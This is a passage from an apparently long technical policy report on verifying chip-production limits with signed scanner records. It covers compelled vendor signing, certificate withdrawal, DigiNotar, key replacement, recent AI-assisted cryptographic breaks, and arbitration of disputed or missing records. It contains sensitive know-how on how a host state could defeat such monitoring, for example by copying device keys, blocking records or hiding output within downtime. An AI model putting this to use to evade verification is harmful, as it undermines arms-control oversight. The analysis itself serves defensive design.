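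Dutch ministers also have an economic reason to resist this law. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's expected sales in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk, and 葉 cited a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. Ma put ASML's income from servicing installed machines at €3.3 billion in the third quarter, or about 28% of its total sales. A dispute over attestation alone would involve far less money, so the Netherlands might give way more easily.

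Even a determined Dutch government might be unable to protect ASML from American pressure. The EU's Blocking Statute can forbid European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. The EU extended it to new American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but large companies such as the French oil group Total left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to the American financial system. ASML depends on American technology at least as heavily as those companies depended on American finance.

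A government's public resistance to a service ban is also weak evidence about whether it cooperates in secret, because it can oppose a trade restriction in parliament while its intelligence service works closely with the Americans.

### What governments can clearly order

The law on exports is fairly clear in all three countries. Dutch ministers grant, refuse and revoke licences under the EU's 2021 export regulation, which lets member states add their own controls for reasons of public security. The 2023 Dutch rules cover certain scanners and the related software and technology, and sending software abroad electronically counts as an export. The government could therefore block a software update for one of these scanners abroad.

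A certificate is harder to classify because it is neither a machine nor a program and contains no technical instructions for using the scanner. European controls on cryptography generally exclude products that only authenticate data or make digital signatures, so a simple signing module might be exempt from them, but it might still need a licence as a part specially designed for a controlled scanner.

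The Dutch government has a stronger emergency power under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which it first used in September 2025 against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. The order let the economics minister block or reverse important company decisions. China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips in response, and the minister suspended the order in November. The case shows that the government will intervene directly in a chip company's affairs, though stopping a harmful decision is different from ordering an engineer to sign false software.

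Japan controls exports of goods and technology under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2023 it added 23 kinds of chip-making equipment to its control list, including advanced immersion scanners such as Nikon's. Exporters need individual permission to send this equipment to China. The Japanese government could withhold permission for a scanner or for controlled technical support, and it faces the same 150-day deadline as the Dutch government. If it refused to match the American rules, Nikon and Canon would have the same problem as ASML, because their machines also contain American technology.

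Governments can also obtain data. American courts can order companies within their jurisdiction to produce documents, sometimes including those held abroad, and can forbid them to discuss the order. ASML's American subsidiaries are clearly within that jurisdiction. The Dutch intelligence services can hack computers, normally after an independent committee approves, and can require people to help them decrypt data.

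None of these laws clearly allows a government to make a vendor sign software that falsifies records. No Dutch or Japanese court appears to have ruled on such an order. A company would have good grounds to object, because a duty to help read encrypted data does not extend to creating false data. However, a secret request might never reach a court, and an intelligence service that expected a refusal could try to steal the key or recruit an employee.

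### Crypto AG

The best-known case of a trusted vendor working secretly for governments is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold more than 120 countries cipher machines for their diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million and hidden their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein.

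The NSA helped design the machines so that the Americans and Germans could break their codes. The machines worked, and customers could not see the weakness. Most employees did not know about it either, and the company fired an engineer who had made Syria's machines more secure. The BND left the arrangement in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

Switzerland's neutrality was part of the appeal for customers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign control since 1993. Switzerland did not warn the buyers, and China could reasonably ask whether the Netherlands, an American ally, would do better.

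Nobody could repeat the purchase with ASML, a listed company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but planting a similar weakness would not require buying the company. A few people who controlled a module's design or the approval of its software could do it while the other employees worked honestly.

Crypto AG's customers made their biggest mistake by trusting a secret design. China and the Soviet Union never bought the company's machines because they were suspicious of its Western ties. An open design and dismantling randomly chosen units would protect a host from making the same mistake with signing modules, but not with the scanner itself.

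### Apple and the order to sign

The closest precedent for a compelled signature involves the work iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered the phone but could not unlock it, because it might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The phone would accept replacement software only if Apple had signed it.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write and sign a version of its software that removed the limit on passcode guesses and worked only on that one phone. The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

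Apple refused. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never given courts the power to order such work, and that forcing it to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech. In a footnote to its reply, the government suggested that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key, and the FBI would do the work.

No court settled the question. The government withdrew its request in March after an outside party unlocked the phone. A month earlier, in a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate had refused to order Apple to unlock a phone, finding that the 1789 Act did not authorize such an order. Neither magistrate's ruling binds other courts.

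In an earlier case, the government did obtain a company's private keys. In 2013 a court secretly ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email provider, to surrender the keys that protected all its customers' traffic. The FBI was investigating only one user, widely understood to be Edward Snowden. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first delivered the keys on paper in tiny print. After the court imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, he supplied them in usable form and then closed the company. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not properly raised his objections in the lower court.

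These cases concerned access to evidence in criminal investigations. An order to make a scanner report false wafer counts would create false evidence, and it would not be needed to carry out any search warrant. American judges would probably be much less willing to approve it. An order to hand over the key would be more dangerous, because the vendor could not see what officials signed with it.

The Apple order also suggests a defence. The FBI wanted software for a single phone, and a government trying to frame one factory might want an update for a single scanner. If modules accepted only software whose hash every party had already received, nobody could send a special version to one machine unnoticed. If module software also needed approval from several sides, a secret order to ASML would most likely target the scanner's own software instead.

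The danger also applies to factories in the United States. If an American factory had to stay within a limit, Washington might want ASML to help hide wafers in Arizona. The United States would be the host country and would have much of its usual leverage over ASML. Beijing would have good reason to distrust ASML's certificates there, even though the company is Dutch.

### Chinese scanner makers

When a Chinese-made scanner is in a Chinese factory, the vendor's home government is also the host government. The leading Chinese scanner company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), has state-owned shareholders.

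Chinese law gives officials broader language to rely on than Dutch or Japanese law does. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law doesn't mention signing false software. Some Chinese lawyers have argued that it creates no power to demand illegal acts, but no company is known to have used that argument in court to refuse such an order.

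A public quarrel like the one between The Hague and Washington would also be much less likely in SMEE's case. Sjoerdsma had to answer to a parliament, ASML's chief executive openly criticised the American plans, and reporters learned about private talks. An outside monitor can learn something from that about the pressure on ASML, but would learn little about the pressure on SMEE from its silence.

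Chinese vendors could still be useful key holders outside China. If SMEE sold a scanner to a factory in another country, the host would no longer be SMEE's home government, and Beijing might have no reason to hide that factory's production. SMEE's position would then resemble ASML's in Taiwan. Inside China, however, a certificate from SMEE would add little to the host's own signature, and the inspectorate itself would have to watch each key being created.

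The MATCH Act could make even that harder. Both introduced versions treat any facility of a Chinese chip equipment maker as restricted, and the House version names SMEE among the companies that warrant comprehensive controls. An inspectorate might need an American licence to send its modules to SMEE's plant to be fitted before the scanners shipped.

Export pressure may also increase the number of scanners with this problem. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned in November that the proposed controls would probably speed up China's development of rival technology, according to Ma. ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but Beijing has more reason to replace foreign machines if it cannot get them repaired. The replacements would come from vendors that Beijing can direct, rather than from one that Washington can pressure.

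## What happens when a key holder withdraws, is hacked or disputes a record

A vendor that lost permission to service scanners, perhaps because of the MATCH Act, might have to stop renewing the scanners' certificates. An inspectorate could stop renewing them because it ran out of money, and a state could leave the agreement. A thief could copy a key without anyone noticing, or a host could deny a record that carried a valid signature. Anyone designing a scheme meant to last for decades should expect all of these.

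### When the issuer stops renewing certificates

Suppose 600 scanners have one-year certificates that expire evenly through the year. If the issuer stops renewing them, 50 scanners drop out each month. After six months 300 are unverified, and after a year all 600 are. With N scanners and certificates that last T months, the number unverified after t months is

N × t/T (until t reaches T)

With five-year certificates, only 60 scanners would therefore be lost in the first six months. But a stolen device key would stay useful for longer. On average, a certificate has half its life left when its key is stolen, which is six months for a one-year certificate and two and a half years for a five-year one. Revoking the certificate should end the danger sooner, but an issuer that has withdrawn may not revoke anything. A hostile issuer could revoke all 600 certificates as it left, much as Nikon revoked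 all its camera certificates. Long certificates therefore protect the host only if the issuer cannot revoke them on its own.

A second issuer would prevent the loss altogether if monitors accepted certificates from either one. But a thief could then target either key. If each issuer had a 1% chance a year of losing control of its key, the chance of this happening at least once in 30 years would be 26% with one issuer and 45% with two. A standby issuer would be safer. Monitors would have its public key from the start but would reject its certificates until the main issuer had withdrawn. The agreement should define withdrawal by something easy to observe, such as 30 days without a reply to a valid renewal request.

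The issuer could also leave a copy of its key in escrow with a third party, which would release it only after the issuer withdrew. But somebody could steal the copy, and after its release two parties would have the same key, so nobody could tell from a certificate which of them had signed it.

Putting certificates in escrow would be better. Each time the issuer renewed a scanner's certificate, it would also sign one for the following year and deposit it with a neutral state. A dishonest custodian could release these certificates early but could not forge new ones. If the issuer withdrew, every scanner would stay verified for another year, and half of them for 18 months. Escrow would not help if a module broke, because the replacement would have a new device key.

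| Arrangement for 600 scanners | Unverified after 6 months | Unverified after 12 months | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year certificates | 300 | 600 | None beyond the basic scheme |
| Five-year certificates | 60 | 120 | A stolen device key may work for years |
| Two active issuers | 0 | 0 | Either issuer can certify a false scanner |
| Issuing key in escrow | 0 after release | 0 after release | A second copy to steal, and confusion over who used it |
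| Next year's certificates in escrow | 0 | 0 | Each certificate vouches for a key further in advance |

The simplest remedy needs no extra keys. The parties could agree to keep accepting a module's records for six months after expiry if the host had asked for a renewal in time. The module can still sign after expiry, and the monitor could see from the hash chain that the same key was still adding to the same series of records. Somebody might have stolen the key since the last check, but inspectors could reduce that risk by visiting the scanners.

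The likelihood of a withdrawal depends on who issues the certificates. If a vendor issues them, one change in export law could affect every scanner it has certified. If the host issues them, it can leave the agreement by refusing to renew them, and no arrangement of keys can prevent that. Under the joint allocation proposed earlier, the host, the inspectorate and any one member of the opposing side sign each certificate. ASML could leave without harm as long as the Netherlands or the United States would sign instead, but nobody could replace the inspectorate, so its key most needs a standby.

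### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, to certify false websites. Browsers trusted DigiNotar to confirm that a site was genuine. The intruder broke in on 17 June and DigiNotar noticed two days later, according to SiliconANGLE (2011), but the intruder was still able to create false certificates between 10 and 20 July.

Investigators eventually found 531 fraudulent DigiNotar certificates. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that someone used one for Google.com to redirect Iranian users to fake versions of Google's sites, affecting 298,140 internet addresses. The public found out only in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the issuers Google used, and DigiNotar was not on it.

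*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final report of the security company Fox-IT, which investigated the DigiNotar breach for the Dutch interior ministry. SecurityWeek reported that the intruder had controlled every certificate server, including the one for government certificates. The intruder had also installed tools that connected servers to the internet even though DigiNotar had cut them off from outside access, so network settings alone would not isolate an issuing computer.

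DigiNotar kept its logs on the hacked servers, and somebody had tampered with the logs. Fox-IT therefore could not treat the lack of suspicious entries as proof that nothing had happened, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. Fox-IT also saw signs that some false certificates remained unidentified.

The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September. But government offices depended on those certificates, so the government asked Microsoft to delay blocking them on Dutch computers, and Microsoft waited about a week longer. Parties to a chip agreement might similarly hesitate to revoke hundreds of scanner certificates.

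### What a public log can and cannot show

After the DigiNotar breach, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. An issuer submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed receipt. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack one. A company can monitor the logs for certificates in its name, so Google could have seen the false Google.com certificate in July 2011 if the system had existed then.

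The log arranges its certificates in a tree of hashes and signs the hash at the top. Anyone who has that hash can check that a certificate is in the log and that nobody has removed an older one. The log's operator might show the US and Chinese governments different versions, but they could catch this by comparing their top hashes every day.

For scanners, the monitor would accept a record only if its certificate was in the log, so the host could see any duplicate certificate that was used. The log could also limit the damage from a break-in. If an intruder controlled the issuer of the 600 one-year certificates for ten weeks, only the 115 or so certificates signed in that time would be suspect, because the other 485 would have been in every party's copy of the log before the break-in.

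A log cannot reveal a copied device key, because the thief uses the genuine certificate and the log contains only one entry. Records might reveal the copy. If the real module and the thief both sign a record numbered 48,213, the monitor receives two different versions. A host that had copied the key could prevent this by blocking the real module's records. An inspector would then have to visit the scanner, read the latest record number and hash from the module, and compare them with those the monitor had received.

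The log also cannot show that the original registration was done honestly. If an operator generated the key on a laptop and the witnesses did not notice, the certificate would look normal. False software would not appear in the log either, unless the parties logged every software version.

### Replacing a stolen issuing key

The parties could replace a stolen issuing key in five steps:

1. They freeze the old key. Existing certificates remain valid, but monitors accept no new ones.
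2. The issuer creates a new key in front of witnesses and gives each government the public key in person. An announcement signed with the old key would prove nothing, since the thief could sign one too.
3. The issuer signs new certificates for all the device keys that were in the log before the break-in. The device keys have not changed, so nobody has to visit those scanners.
4. Inspectors visit the other scanners and compare each module's public key with its certificate. For 115 scanners, ten teams taking two days over each would need 23 working days.
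5. Monitors delete the old public key.

Replacing the software-approval key is harder because each module contains the matching public key and uses it to check updates. A thief with the old private key could make the modules trust the thief's own key instead. To prevent this, the manufacturer could build in a second public key whose private key stayed in a safe until the parties needed it. If the parties lost both private keys, they would have to replace the modules.

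Even a planned key replacement can take longer than expected. ICANN postponed its first replacement of the internet's root key from October 2017 to October 2018 because it was unsure whether enough computers had the new key. Replacing a key would be easier for a chip inspectorate, because it would have a list of every scanner.

The party that lost a key should create the new one but should not be able to veto the replacement. If each certificate carried separate signatures, the other parties' keys would still be sound. If one share of a quorum key were stolen, the holders could jointly generate new shares of the same key. This would make the stolen share useless without requiring any change to the scanners.

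If every replacement needed new consent, a host could demand a higher production limit in return. The parties should therefore consent in the agreement to any replacement that leaves each party's powers unchanged.

### When the signature method fails

A scanner could still be in use when its signatures have become forgeable. A signing module built 20 years ago might well have used 1,024-bit RSA. In September 2026 researchers showed that they could forge such a signature without extracting the private key, in an experiment that took five months. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents then repeated the attack in under four days. The agents cut the computing needed for one forgery from 1,380 to 391 years of work by a single processor core, mainly through better code.

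The attack would not work directly on the scanner module described here. It needs about four billion signing requests, and a scanner exposing 220 wafers an hour would take over 2,000 years to produce that many records. A host could send requests faster, but the attacker must also choose the data to sign, and the method fails if the module calculates the hash itself. A module should therefore never sign a hash that another computer supplies.

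DeepMind's other result matters more for a fleet. After preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one 1,024-bit key, an attacker could break each further key with about a thirtieth of that work. Attacking 600 scanners would then take about 21 times as much work as attacking one. Nobody has implemented this method, and Antipov described no practical threat to 2,048-bit keys. However, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) noted that the September technique also lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses.

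On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, said both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind that cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant methods in the first half of 2027.

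Neither statement names the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several unconfirmed reports. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve methods were affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which does not necessarily mean that anyone can attack it in practice.

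If these reports are right, the problem could extend to most signature methods that suit a scanner, including ECDSA and perhaps FROST. It would also weaken the case for using RSA to prevent hidden messages. An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones would in effect have a copy of every device key, and the certificate log would show nothing unusual.

The risk that a cryptographic method will be broken is less urgent for signatures than for encryption, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them years later. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts it. Before an old method fails, the parties could hash all their past records and sign the result with new keys. Nobody could then add a forged, backdated record to that collection.

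The newer methods may not be permanent either. Anthropic published a result in November that slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company sees no practical break but is "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an AI-assisted attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, another candidate for quantum-resistant signatures. According to Otto's summary of the NSA's advice, being able to replace a method matters as much as the method's strength. The NSA also advises organisations to identify equipment they cannot update, and signing modules should always be updatable.

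Each module could sign every record with two unrelated methods, so a forger would have to break both. An ML-DSA signature is about 3.3 kilobytes, so 4,800 of them a day would add only 16 megabytes. The host would have to guard against hidden messages in both signatures. Modules should also have enough memory and computing power for a method that nobody has chosen yet. Otherwise, the parties would have to fit new modules, which could take ten teams over a year for 600 scanners.

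The December disclosures also suggest that any party should be able to demand a switch to the next signing method on an agreed list without giving a reason. American officials have been told about weaknesses that their Chinese counterparts may not know of, and a state in that position could forge the other side's signatures while publicly calling the method safe. A limit of one such demand every few years, waived if an attack on the method is published, would discourage abuse.

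### A record that the host calls false

Suppose validly signed records show that scanner 12 exposed 2,000 wafers on the night of 9 June, which puts the factory over its limit, but the host insists that the scanner was switched off. An arbiter would first check the log for a second certificate, then ask who could have produced the records if they were false.

| Who controls the keys | Who could have made a false record | What an arbiter could conclude |
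|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The vendor, a government directing it, or an intruder | Little, unless other evidence supports the record |
| Host | The host, or a thief with its key | The host is answerable, whether it cheated or lost its key |
| Inspectorate | Its staff, a state that had recruited one of them, or an intruder | The record is probably true if an outside audit finds the key in order |
| Host and inspectorate jointly | Both together, or anyone who deceived both modules | Stolen keys are unlikely, so the scanner and its sensor need examining |

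The strength of the evidence depends on how easily someone could have faked it. Suppose the arbiter starts with a 10% suspicion that the factory broke its limit, and real cheating would produce such a record 90% of the time. If forgery or a fault would produce it 5% of the time in an honest factory, the probability of cheating rises to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 67%

That is too low for a serious penalty. If joint control reduced the 5% to 0.1%, the result would be 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an arbiter could treat identical records differently depending on how the keys are held.

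If the vendor held the keys, the host could blame ASML or Washington, and an arbiter who suspected ASML could not rely on its files. An inspectorate's files would raise the same problem if it were accused, so the inspectorate should not also be the arbiter.

Joint control would not clear the vendor completely. If the scanner's software reported wafers that did not exist, both modules would sign the false records even if neither had been compromised. The arbiter would need to compare the software with the approved version and check the light source for the wear that 2,000 exposures would cause.

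A host that wanted to leave the agreement might forge a record against itself. An impossible record, such as 40,000 wafers from one scanner in a day, would seem to prove that the system was insecure. Forgery would be easiest if the host held the keys, but a host that had extracted a foreign module's key could do the same and blame the foreign party. Inspectors should therefore remove the module and examine it for tampering before anyone repairs or resets it.

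### A record that never arrived

A host can also blame a fault for missing records. Suppose scanner 12 sends record 48,213, sends nothing for nine hours and then resumes. If the next record is number 50,194, the module signed 1,980 records that nobody forwarded. The module should have kept copies, so the host can be told to produce them, and a refusal would count heavily against the host.

If the next number is 48,214, the module registered no wafers. The scanner may have been idle, or somebody may have disconnected the sensor. The module could sign an hourly message to confirm that it was working, even when there was nothing to record. If those messages continued, the module had power, and the remaining question would be whether the sensor was connected. If they stopped, the module was off or broken.

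An arbiter could not presume guilt from a single gap, because even a module that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A dishonest host could therefore hide the 1,000 wafers from the earlier example within normal downtime.

Two modules would make this excuse much weaker. If they failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year, so a nine-hour silence from both would suggest a shared cause, such as a power cut, a broken sensor or interference by the host. Power records and the scanner's own log might show which it was, though the host could have altered them.

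If the issuer revoked a certificate or failed to renew it, the host would not be to blame. The records would still carry the module's signature, and the arbiter could use them along with other evidence.

### Terms to agree in advance

An issuer should have to give at least a year's notice before withdrawing, and to renew every certificate that expires in the meantime. But a promise of notice is not enough. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in January 2003 claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A government might also forbid a vendor to keep its promise. The standby issuer and the escrowed certificates should therefore be ready before the agreement takes effect.

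By default, an unsigned period should count against the host's allowance as if the scanner had run at full speed, so that the host gains nothing by causing a gap. Nine unsigned hours on each of ten scanners would count as 19,800 exposures, or 990 finished wafers at 20 exposures per wafer. An honest host in the earlier example, with modules that worked 99.9% of the time, would lose about 0.4% of its allowance unless it could show that the scanners had been idle. The rule should not apply when another party has refused to renew a certificate or supply a module, as long as the host admits inspectors.

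Emergency revocation has to be fast but hard to abuse. Any single party could suspend a device key for 72 hours, but permanent revocation would need the inspectorate and one other party. The module would keep signing during a suspension, and those records would count if the suspicion proved wrong. A limit on how many scanners one party could suspend at once would stop it from shutting down a rival's reporting. Any party could also freeze an issuing key, but for no more than 30 days, because 50 of the 600 scanners would need new certificates in that time.

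Fallback inspection would have to begin within days. Posting one inspector beside each of 600 scanners around the clock would require about 3,000 people. Counting finished wafers as they left the building would take far fewer, and the 200 resident inspectors estimated earlier could do it in 20 factories. An inspectorate with only 50 inspectors for quarterly visits could cover five of those factories at once. The agreement would need to name a reserve of trained inspectors from other states and oblige hosts to approve them in advance, because a host in a dispute would have a strong incentive to delay their visas.
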